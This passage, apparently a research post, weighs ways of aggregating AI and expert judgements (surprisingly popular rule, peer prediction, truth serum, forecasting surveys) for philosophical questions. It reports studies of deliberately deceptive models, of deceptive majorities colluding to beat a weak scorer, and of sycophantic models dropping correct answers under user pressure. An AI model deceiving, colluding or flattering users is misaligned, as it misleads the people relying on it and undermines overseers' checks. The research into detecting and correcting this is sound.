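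But a larger advantage doesn't necessarily mean more right answers. Suppose there are two possible answers and every model is right 75% of the time, so any two models agree 62.5% of the time. The right answer's expected advantage is then 0.25 votes per model under majority voting and 0.19 under the surprisingly popular rule. Yet the two rules always choose the same answer, because when all the models are equally accurate, subtracting the predictions shrinks every lead by the same factor and never reverses one.

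The rules can disagree only when the models differ. With two answers and shuffled labels, the surprisingly popular rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each model's vote counts for 1 − *r*, where *r* is its average correlation with the other models. The correlation between two models is twice their rate of agreement, minus 1. The rule therefore gives less weight to models that usually agree with the others.

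Ai and colleagues propose an *inverse* rule, which replaces each model's prediction with the one it would have made if it had given the other answer. Each vote then counts for 1 + *r*, so models that usually agree with the others get more weight. This makes sense if the models err independently, because accurate models then agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

For example, suppose two models are always right and two answer at random. The accurate models always agree, so each of their votes counts for 4/3 under the inverse rule and 2/3 under the original one, while a random model's vote counts for 1. If both random models are wrong, the models split two to two, and the inverse rule picks the right answer while the original rule picks the wrong one. The inverse rule is always right, majority voting with random tie-breaking is right 7/8 of the time, and the original rule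 is right 3/4 of the time.

The result changes if models agree because they are copies of one another. Suppose there are five models, each right 70% of the time, but three of them always give the same answer because they had the same training:

| Rule | Weight of each copy | Weight of each other model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Inverse rule | 1.58 | 1.16 | 70% |
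| Surprisingly popular rule | 0.42 | 0.84 | 78% |

The copies always win under majority voting and the inverse rule, but the two independent models can outvote them under the surprisingly popular rule, so the copies have no more influence than a single voter should. The theorem's ranking therefore depends on the voters being independent, and language models often are not.

However, Ai and colleagues also tested groups of related models. They combined a strong and a weak model from each of two families, and the inverse rule beat majority voting in all 18 tests. Agreement in these groups was apparently still a good enough sign of accuracy for the rule to work.

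The best of their methods estimates each model's accuracy from its pattern of agreement, again without an answer key. It then weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the model is right. With two possible answers, a 90% accurate model gets a weight of 2.2 and a 60% accurate one gets 0.4. With four strong models, this method raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each. The best single model got 91.0%, but an organiser without an answer key could not have known which model that was.

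Shared errors remained the main obstacle. On 13,886 of the MMLU questions, at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17% of these questions, the inverse rule on 19% and the best method on 25%.

### What shuffling the labels removes

The surprisingly popular rule is meant to correct a group's shared leaning towards one answer, such as art professionals' reluctance to call any painting expensive. Shuffling the labels can prevent the rule from detecting such a leaning.

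Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the paintings in a collection are expensive. If 30% of professionals call an expensive painting expensive and 10% call a cheap one expensive, a majority vote calls every painting cheap. When a painting is expensive, ideal respondents who know these figures predict, on average, that about 21% will vote "expensive". The actual share, 30%, is higher than predicted, so the rule correctly picks "expensive".

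Now suppose the organiser tosses a coin for each painting to decide whether "expensive" is called A or B, and calculates the predictions from how often the professionals agree. Two professionals agree 58% of the time about expensive paintings and 82% about cheap ones, or 70% overall. Each voter therefore counts as predicting 70% support for her own answer and 30% for the other. For an expensive painting, the average predicted share for "expensive" is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30%, or 42%. The actual share is 30%, so the rule now wrongly picks "cheap". It has become a majority vote because the predictions no longer reflect how rare "expensive" votes are.

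Ai and colleagues argue that shuffling loses no information in the worst case. But their argument assumes that a model is equally accurate whichever label is correct, which rules out leaning toward one label. The professionals in the example don't fit this assumption, because they are right about 30% of expensive paintings and 90% of cheap ones.

Ai and colleagues also extend their theorem to questions of varying difficulty, but they still assume that on every question each model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. With enough independent models, the most common answer would then nearly always be right. The assumption excludes questions like the one about Philadelphia, on which most respondents are wrong.

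Shuffling makes sense for multiple-choice questions, where the letter A means nothing, but less so when the answers mean the same thing in every question, as "yes" and "no" do in a set of questions about whether various things exist. If philosophers or models are too ready to say "yes" to these questions, shuffling hides that tendency.

In the researchers' own experiments, the theorem was a poor guide to accuracy. They tested 16 combinations of four models on MMLU and on two sets of two-answer questions. UltraFeedback asks which of two responses is better, and ARMMAN asks whether a particular mother in India will listen to her next automated health message. Their published results give these comparisons between the surprisingly popular rule and majority voting:

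| Questions | Combinations in which the surprisingly popular rule did better | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 15 of 16 | +1.5 points |
| MMLU | 0 of 16 | −2.3 points |
| ARMMAN | 4 of 16 | −2.7 points |

The UltraFeedback result is puzzling if the labels carry no information. With four models and two answers, the weights should normally matter only when the vote is tied. The original and inverse rules break every tie in opposite ways, so a gain for one should be a loss for the other. Yet the inverse rule also gained on UltraFeedback, by 1.6 points on average.

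A possible explanation is that some models favour an option because of its position, which shuffling the answers does not prevent. On ARMMAN, one weak model chose option A 76% of the time and another only 21%, and Ai and colleagues found similar biases on the other questions. Both rules use predictions that include these biases, so both can correct for them. If this explanation is right, the surprisingly popular rule helped because the group still leaned towards an answer for reasons unrelated to the truth.

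### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts others

Peer prediction uses models' answers differently. Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model, which they call the *expert*, to predict what other models wrote. The expert can be small and need not know the right answer. The procedure has six steps:

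1. Several models write full answers to a question, including their reasoning.
2. The organiser picks two of them and calls them Alice and Bob. She shows the expert three other questions with both models' answers, so that it can learn how they usually respond.
3. She shows the expert the new question and Alice's answer, and records the probability it gives to the exact text of Bob's answer.
4. She repeats the test without any of Alice's answers.
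5. Alice's score is the logarithm of the probability with her answers minus the logarithm of the probability without them.
6. The organiser repeats this for every pair of models and every expert, and averages the scores.

Suppose the expert gives Bob's answer a probability of 20% without seeing Alice's answer. If her answer raises this to 60%, Alice scores ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, she scores −0.69.

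This scoring method can favour a correct minority. An ideal expert might know the invented numbers in the Philadelphia model but not which city is the capital. Before seeing any answers, she expects 83% of people to say "yes". She raises this to 86% if Alice says "yes" and lowers it to 71% if Alice says "no". The actual share is 67%, so "no" improves her predictions and "yes" makes them worse. Averaged over the whole group, "no" scores +0.08 and "yes" scores −0.03, although most people say "yes".

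In slides for a talk on *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu gives a more intuitive example. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before returning to its starting point? The correct answer is four, though three seems obvious. The question appeared in an American college admissions test in 1982, and its writers got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can easily see why others would say three, but someone who says three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. Better-informed people can often predict the mistakes of less-informed ones, but not the reverse.

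### Repairing a dishonest model

Qiu and colleagues used these scores to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Then they tried to restore its accuracy without an answer key. They collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert of only 135 million parameters. Finally, they trained the less accurate model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs.

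Training on peer prediction scores restored most of the model's lost accuracy. Training it on scores from a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction training had little effect on models that nobody had spoiled, so it seems to have restored honesty without adding much knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Surprisingly, the scores did this better when the expert was much weaker than the models it helped evaluate. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

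They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and Alice to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony changes little. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so it helps a lot if honest and hurts a lot if false, and the scores for honest and false testimony differ more.

With one expert of 360 million parameters, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 54% of questions when the model was no larger than the expert, and on 79% when the model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. But the trend has exceptions. When Qwen2.5-7B acted as the expert for two copies of itself, the honest copy still outscored the deceptive one on 74% of questions.

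### What peer prediction assumes

In theory, each model gets its highest expected score by being honest, provided that the others are honest and that all the models and experts share a prior. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for models with different priors. This version requires a large and varied pool of models and experts whose beliefs do not differ too much.

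These results do not rule out collusion. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, the scores favoured honesty when one of four models was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. A much smaller expert usually gave better results against deceptive majorities. Qiu also notes in the slides that a model gains nothing by reporting information that no other model has, because it would not help predict the others' answers. A new and correct philosophical argument could therefore earn no reward until other models had it too.

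The scores are also much better at detecting deception than at identifying correct answers. Their correlation with correctness on individual questions was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest. Qiu and colleagues attribute such low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a binary outcome. But that comparison would still allow a correlation of about 0.80 if half the answers were right and a normally distributed score separated them perfectly from the wrong ones.

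The scores did better at ranking overall performance by subject. Average scores and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for philosophy, where the method would be most useful.

Peer prediction probably succeeded where voting failed because its task was easier. The voting experiments involved finding correct answers that most of the models didn't give, while in the peer prediction experiments most of the useful information was already there, though some models' answers concealed it. Full written answers also reveal much more than a "yes" or "no". But if all the models make the same honest mistake, an answer containing it will help the expert predict the others, and peer prediction may reward that answer.

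### Training a model with the truth serum

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to train models, aiming to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. For example, a model may be able to identify a statement as false but still call it true after the user says it is.

For each true-or-false question, the researchers told the model what the user thought and had it answer 64 times. Each time, the model also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers calculated a truth serum score for each response, as if the 64 responses came from 64 people, and trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions.

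Two of the truth serum's assumptions fit this arrangement unusually well. All 64 responses come from the same model, so they share a prior, and the model generates each one separately, so they are independent once the model and the prompt are fixed. The unknown "world" is then the model's tendency to give each answer. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group, a response that copies the user has a lower expected score than an honest one, but not that training will make the model less sycophantic.

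They trained a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on 100 new questions. Before training, it changed its answer on 23% of them when the user expressed an opinion. Afterwards, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training the same model in the same way with correct answers gave a similar result. A simpler method, which trained it on ready-made examples with correct answers, reduced the changed answers to 1% and needed about an eightieth of the computation.

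Mytsyk and colleagues also tried other rewards. The table gives the change in the share of answers that switched under pressure:

| Reward | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 |
| Information score only | +24 |
| Prediction score only | −14 |
| Correct answers | −18 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 |

Training with the information score alone did nothing to keep the predictions accurate, and the model began to give the same answer to almost every question. This supports the theory, which requires both scores. But the prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full truth serum, even though it does not depend on the model's answer. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this. They suggest, among other possibilities, that the promise in the instructions of a reward for surprisingly common answers made the model less likely to agree with the user.

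The two versions of the truth serum that give higher scores to rarer answers, the full one and the peer truth serum, both worked. The robust version made the model more sycophantic, even though it has better guarantees for small groups. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the higher scores for rare answers matter more than the guarantee of honesty, but they ran each experiment only once.

The results were also weaker on four other models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the same test, the share of answers that changed fell by 9 percentage points on one model, after the researchers used correct answers to choose which version of it to keep. On the other three, the share rose by 1 to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions for more turns on average, and the increase was statistically significant for three. Much larger models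 may respond differently.

Mytsyk and colleagues warn that their results "say nothing about correctness". Accuracy rose because most of the model's initial answers were already right, and before the training it had been abandoning them under pressure. If those answers had been wrong, the same training would have made it keep them. On the question of whether there are moral facts, it would presumably learn to defend whichever answer it already tended to give.

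## Asking an AI to forecast expert opinion

An organiser could leave the voting to human experts and have an AI forecast their votes. The PhilPapers Surveys covered thirty questions in 2009 and a hundred in 2020, but philosophers argue about thousands. An AI that had learned to forecast such surveys could estimate what philosophers would say about questions the surveys have not covered. There are at least three ways to turn its estimates into a judgement.

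In design A, the AI makes a *consensus forecast*, a prediction of how experts' answers are or will be distributed. The organiser takes the most common answer in the forecast as the AI's judgement. She can train the AI on any survey of experts' answers, using a proper scoring rule, because the survey result is the outcome being forecast.

In design B, the AI forecasts the share of experts who will give each answer and the average share that the experts themselves will predict. The organiser subtracts the second forecast from the first to get the surprise gap, and takes the answer with a positive gap. For this she needs surveys that collected both answers and vote predictions, and there are few. One is the 2009 PhilPapers Survey with its Metasurvey. Another is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), which used the same approach with researchers in language processing. It focused on controversies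 where researchers might misjudge what their field believes, for example because of social media or a few dominant voices.

In design C, the AI joins the panel. It gives its own answer and predicts the vote, and the Bayesian truth serum rewards it like any other member.

| | What the AI reports | Data that score it | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The expected vote | Experts' answers | Forecasting the vote |
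| B | The expected vote and the experts' expected predictions | Experts' answers and vote predictions | Forecasting the vote and what experts think the vote will be |
| C | Its own answer and vote prediction | Experts' answers and vote predictions | Giving a surprisingly common answer and forecasting the vote |

In A and B, the AI learns to forecast survey results, which anyone can check, and the organiser works out the judgement afterwards, so the AI never has to give an opinion. In C, the reward depends on the judgement itself.

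### Whose surprise counts

Suppose the AI makes perfect forecasts in the Philadelphia model, where two thirds of the group wrongly vote "yes". Under A, "yes" leads by 67% to 33%, so the AI's judgement is wrong, and better forecasting could not correct it. Under B, the AI also forecasts that the group will predict an 81% "yes" vote on average. "No" gets 33% of the vote, 14 points more than the predicted 19%, so the AI correctly judges that the answer is "no".

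Comparing the vote with the AI's own forecast of it can't replace the second forecast, even though the AI is presumably a better forecaster than the experts. If the AI correctly expects 67% to vote "yes", the gap is zero. If its forecast is slightly off, the gap only shows the direction of its error. A forecast of 70% would make "no" surprisingly popular, and a forecast of 64% would do the same for "yes".

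The experts' 81% is useful because it reflects their doubt about which world they are in. An AI that knew the model's numbers but nothing about Pennsylvania could give a similar figure, since it would expect 83% to say "yes". But training would reward it for predicting 67% instead. As its forecasts improved, the gap between its forecast and the actual vote would become less useful.

### Why the truth serum doesn't keep the AI honest

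Design C seems attractive because it asks for the AI's own opinion and is meant to reward honesty. The proof that it rewards honesty assumes that each respondent is drawn from the population. Her own opinion is therefore evidence about the others' opinions, and honesty is rewarded because that evidence changes how she expects them to answer.

An AI that has read the whole field has already seen thousands of philosophers' opinions, so its own opinion adds almost nothing to what it knows about theirs. Whatever it believes about the question, it will expect the same votes and the same predictions from the panel. It therefore maximizes its expected score by giving whichever answer it expects to have the higher information score. This is design B with a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one, except that the AI presents the result as its own view.

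This does no harm in the Philadelphia model, because an AI that knew the vote would also know that "no" was true. It does harm when the AI knows something the panel doesn't. For example, the closed school of philosophers' view is surprisingly popular whether or not it is true. If the AI finds a mistake in the school's central argument, it gets an information score of −0.13 for rejecting the view and +0.68 for endorsing it.

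There is also evidence that AIs do not resemble philosophers drawn at random. The philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to a variety of models (Northeastern University, *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*). The models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers, and they were more favourable to vegetarian and vegan diets than philosophers were. An AI that treated its own opinion as a sample of philosophers' opinions would predict their votes poorly.

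When Mytsyk and colleagues trained models with the truth serum, they avoided this problem by drawing the whole panel from one model. They argue that no single response can reveal how often the model would give each answer, so each panel member's own signal is still informative. That panel contained no experts, though, and it is hard to see how an organiser could assemble a panel of experts that also fits the proof.

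### The cost of a second forecast

That leaves B as the serious alternative to A. Its weakness is that it subtracts one uncertain number from another. Suppose the errors in the two forecasts are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. The chance of getting the gap's sign right depends on how large the true gap is:

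| True surprise gap | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 55% |
| 5 points | 72% |
| 8 points | 83% |
| 14 points | 95% |
| 20 points | 99% |

Design A needs only one forecast. If 67% of experts hold a view and the AI's error has the same standard deviation, Design A identifies the leading answer more than 99% of the time.

The errors would usually be too small to reverse a gap as large as Philadelphia's. But four of the six minority views that were surprisingly popular among philosophers in 2009 had gaps of about a point or less, and on those questions B would do little better than chance.

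Forecasting errors also do more damage in one direction. Most of the time the majority view is the surprisingly popular one, so there are more opportunities to overturn the majority by mistake than to overturn it correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 questions:

- On 80 of them the majority view is surprisingly popular by 8 points, and it is true 80% of the time.
- On the other 20 the minority view is surprisingly popular by 8 points, and it is true 70% of the time.

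Always siding with the majority gives 70 right answers, and applying the surprisingly popular rule to a real survey gives 78. Design B, with its 6-point errors, gives only about 68. It detects 17 of the 20 surprisingly popular minorities but also flags 14 that don't exist. To match A, it would need to reduce the standard deviation of each forecast's error to about 5.3 points.

A more cautious version of B would choose a minority answer only if the forecast gap were at least 10 points. In this example it would get about 72 right, slightly better than A. Or the organiser could use the forecasts to decide which questions to put to real experts, then apply the rule to the experts' own answers and predictions.

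Assuming that the errors are independent may understate the AI's accuracy. If an AI overestimates the support for a view, it may also overestimate how much support the experts will predict, and some of the error will cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the chance of getting the sign of a 5-point gap right rises from 72% to 80%.

### How well models forecast opinion

For surveys of the general public, a forecast error of 6 points is realistic. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, on new releases of opinion surveys. About 6% of responses would have had to change to match the forecasts for particular groups, and between 3% and 4% to match those for new questions.

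Models can also predict opinions about unwritten social rules well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to estimate how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and place. Its estimates were closer to the average rating than those of any of the 555 human participants. The comparison favours the model, because it was asked to forecast the average while the participants gave their own judgements. GPT-4.5 also made some large errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, it predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the average was 6.4. Later models' errors were correlated, so averaging their forecasts would remove only part of the error.

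Training on survey data seems to help. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict households' economic behaviour and beliefs. Fable 5.1 came close to a standard statistical program but did not beat it overall. Small open models outperformed the leading models on numerical tasks after the researchers trained them for these tasks and averaged 16 predictions. An organiser could do the same for design A, but she has much less to train on for design B.

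Since A and B need only the totals, it is probably safer for her to ask the model for the totals directly than to have it simulate the experts one by one. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, but predicted individuals' answers no better than a table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. The models also relied on stereotypes. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' simulated answers. Larger models were no less prone to this.

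A forecast can also get the average right and the distribution wrong. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, used an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. Models that matched the average purchase well could still get the spread badly wrong. This can't happen on a question with two answers, because the average determines both shares, but it could happen on a question with several positions.

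#### Forecasting experts

There is less evidence on experts, and it is less encouraging. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had GPT-3.5 impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements about whether science describes reality. The model's average ratings were off by 8.4 points out of 100 for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. The prompts told the model which position each philosopher preferred, which gave away much of the answer. But the errors were about the same size for the physicists, whose prompts gave only details such as field and experience.

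In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked seven models to simulate 277 philosophers from their professional profiles. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every philosopher the same answer. The models also made specialists' views too uniform. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the simulations the average difference was 69 points. Errors were largest in the philosophy of religion.

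Exaggerated agreement need not hurt design A, because overstating a majority doesn't change which answer has it. But the exaggeration can make design B give the wrong answer. If the AI forecasts an 82% yes vote on Philadelphia when the real figure is 67%, and correctly forecasts that the group will predict 81%, "yes" becomes surprisingly popular and B gives the same wrong answer as A.

Other fields besides philosophy may have this problem. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models standing in for computer security experts agreed only weakly with the real experts, even in aggregate.

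#### Forecasting what people think others think

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested something close to B's second forecast. A survey of 125 countries had asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to help address climate change, and what share of their compatriots they thought would do so. Four models estimated the average guess in each country. Their average errors were:

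| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.8 |

An average error of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 6 if the errors are normally distributed, so the best of these models roughly matched the assumption in the calculations above. But the researchers had given the models the percentage of people in each country who were actually willing to give. When they gave Claude only the country's name, its average error was 7.6 points. An AI forecasting a survey that hasn't taken place would be in a similar position, although newer models may do better.

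The two least accurate models overestimated how well people know one another's views. People underestimated their compatriots' willingness by 29 points on average, but these models put the gap at about 15 because they relied too heavily on the true figure. The same mistake would be especially bad for B, because it would make surprise gaps look smaller than they are.

Opinion on unfamiliar questions may be even harder to forecast. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret arbitrary material, and how they predict social groups will interpret it. People exaggerated real differences between groups, while the models' predictions bore no relation to the human answers.

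No published study seems to have tested design B as a whole, by having an AI forecast both experts' answers and their predictions of the vote and then checking the surprisingly popular answer against the truth.

### What B can and cannot add

The main argument for B is that it can favour a minority's answer without anyone having to judge which philosophical arguments are good. However good A's forecasts become, they can only show what most experts think, so A can never correct the experts. An AI could also forecast the predictions of a view's supporters and opponents separately, which can't be recovered from the published averages from 2009. The organiser could then calculate prediction-normalised votes, or look for a school whose members overestimate their own numbers.

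However, design B provides no argument. It may report that a view will beat its prediction by 14 points, but this gives a philosopher who doubts the view no premise to examine or objection to answer. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates the difference with an imaginary chatbot in 1543, asked about Copernicus's new theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. An honest chatbot that trusts received opinion says the theory is false. A truth-seeking one considers how well the theory explains and predicts astronomical observations. Design B would check whether the theory had more supporters than astronomers expected. If 2% accepted it and astronomers predicted 1% on average, B would favour Copernicus's theory, but only because astronomers had underestimated its support, as they might also underestimate the size of a secret sect.

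B also assumes that experts mispredict the vote only because they are unsure of the truth. If they have instead misjudged their colleagues, an accurate forecast of their predictions will reproduce the misjudgement. For example, people underestimate their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action by 29 points, but that error is very little evidence about whether people ought to pay.

Finally, B cannot go beyond what experts already believe. A view that nobody holds gets no votes, and nobody can predict a share below zero, so its surprise gap can't be positive. If the AI discovered a correct theory of consciousness, B would reject it until some philosophers had accepted it. On some questions there may be no expert opinion. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the example of an advanced AI that must decide whether some way of influencing people counts as manipulation,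 in a situation too complicated for any human to understand.

Publishing the forecasts would also shrink the gaps that B relies on, just as publishing the results of a real poll would.

### Other ways to get philosophy from an AI

Rival proposals try to make the AI itself good at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that it is possible in principle to build AIs that find the true answers to major moral questions. One reason for optimism is that people already know things they cannot check, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. Evolution did not select for philosophical ability, so that ability may come with general intelligence.

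If so, AIs might become competent philosophers by default as they improve at everything else. But better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI that started from the wrong intuitions would still reach wrong conclusions.

Another proposal is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and for the best AIs to then grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each grader to recognise when philosophy is better than its own. It also couldn't settle a dispute between the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian if they reasoned equally well. Carlsmith suggests training on excellent human examples and using AI help to evaluate work that humans can't evaluate alone. He warns that agreement among philosophers feels much less like "ground truth" than the feedback available in empirical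 fields.

The ladder can reward a new argument that no expert has accepted, but somebody has to judge whether the argument is good. Design B doesn't need that judgement because it doesn't use arguments, which also means it can't reward a new one.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is arguably one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to form beliefs in different ways. Some might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and others on simple theories. The developers would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, then trust those AIs on questions that can't be checked.

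The plan assumes that good habits of thought carry over from one kind of question to another. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* provides some evidence that they may not. When the researchers varied the instructions they gave to models, accuracy at forecasting events did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing academic papers. They describe the work as preliminary, and changing a model's instructions is a much smaller intervention than training it to reason differently.

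Bentham's Bulldog also suggests using several methods and trusting them where they agree. B could be one of them, but its agreement with a ladder of philosophers and AIs would be weak confirmation, because both start from the opinions of the same profession. Shulman's plan suggests a better use of B, as one more way of forming beliefs to test on questions with checkable answers.

### A test on mathematical conjectures

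Open conjectures in mathematics would be a better test than state capitals, which any capable AI knows. Conjectures are also much closer to philosophical questions. If a conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, and experts who can't look up the answer base their opinions partly on arguments and partly on what their teachers thought. Unlike philosophical questions, however, many conjectures are eventually proved or disproved.

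Until recently, the answers came too slowly for a test of this kind, but AI has changed that. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a system of polynomials can be inverted, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

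A test could work like this:

1. The organiser lists several hundred open conjectures, from famous ones to minor ones, before anyone knows which will be settled. She turns each into a question with two answers, "true" and "false".
2. The AI forecasts how mathematicians in each field will answer and what they will predict. It also gives its own answer.
3. The mathematicians answer and predict. The organiser keeps the results secret, so that they can't influence anyone's later opinion.
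4. As people and AIs settle the conjectures, the organiser compares the correct answers with those of A, B, the AI itself, the real majority and the real surprisingly popular rule.

If B fails, surveying the mathematicians as well as forecasting their answers can show whether poor forecasts are the reason. If the surprisingly popular answers from the survey are accurate but B's are not, the AI needs to forecast better. If the survey's surprisingly popular answers are no more accurate than the majority's, better forecasts won't help.

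The conjectures that AI has already settled show that the test is feasible, but they can't be included unless someone recorded mathematicians' answers and predictions beforehand. The test would also need many more conjectures, because A and B differ only when the surprisingly popular answer is a minority answer. That happened on about one question in five in the 2009 philosophy data. If B were right on 70% of such questions, the organiser would need about 50 of them for an 80% chance of distinguishing B's advantage from luck. At the rate in the philosophy data, that would require about 250 settled conjectures.

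The settled conjectures may also be an unrepresentative sample. A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, and an AI may find counterexamples more easily than proofs. If most of the settled conjectures are false, a method biased towards "false" will look more accurate than it is. The organiser should report the results for true and false conjectures separately, and compare them with the results of always answering "false".

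Both designs would give the wrong answer on some conjectures. Suppose 95% of mathematicians had believed the unit distance conjecture and had predicted, on average, that 93% would believe it. Under both A and B, the answer would have been "true". The AI that disproved the conjecture did so by doing mathematics, so on some questions the AI's own answer may well be more accurate than any forecast of what mathematicians think.

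Mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, and they have seen many conjectures settled, so they have a better idea than philosophers of how much support a false claim tends to attract. B would therefore have an easier task in this test than in philosophy. If B couldn't beat A on conjectures, there would be little reason to prefer B on whether there are moral facts.
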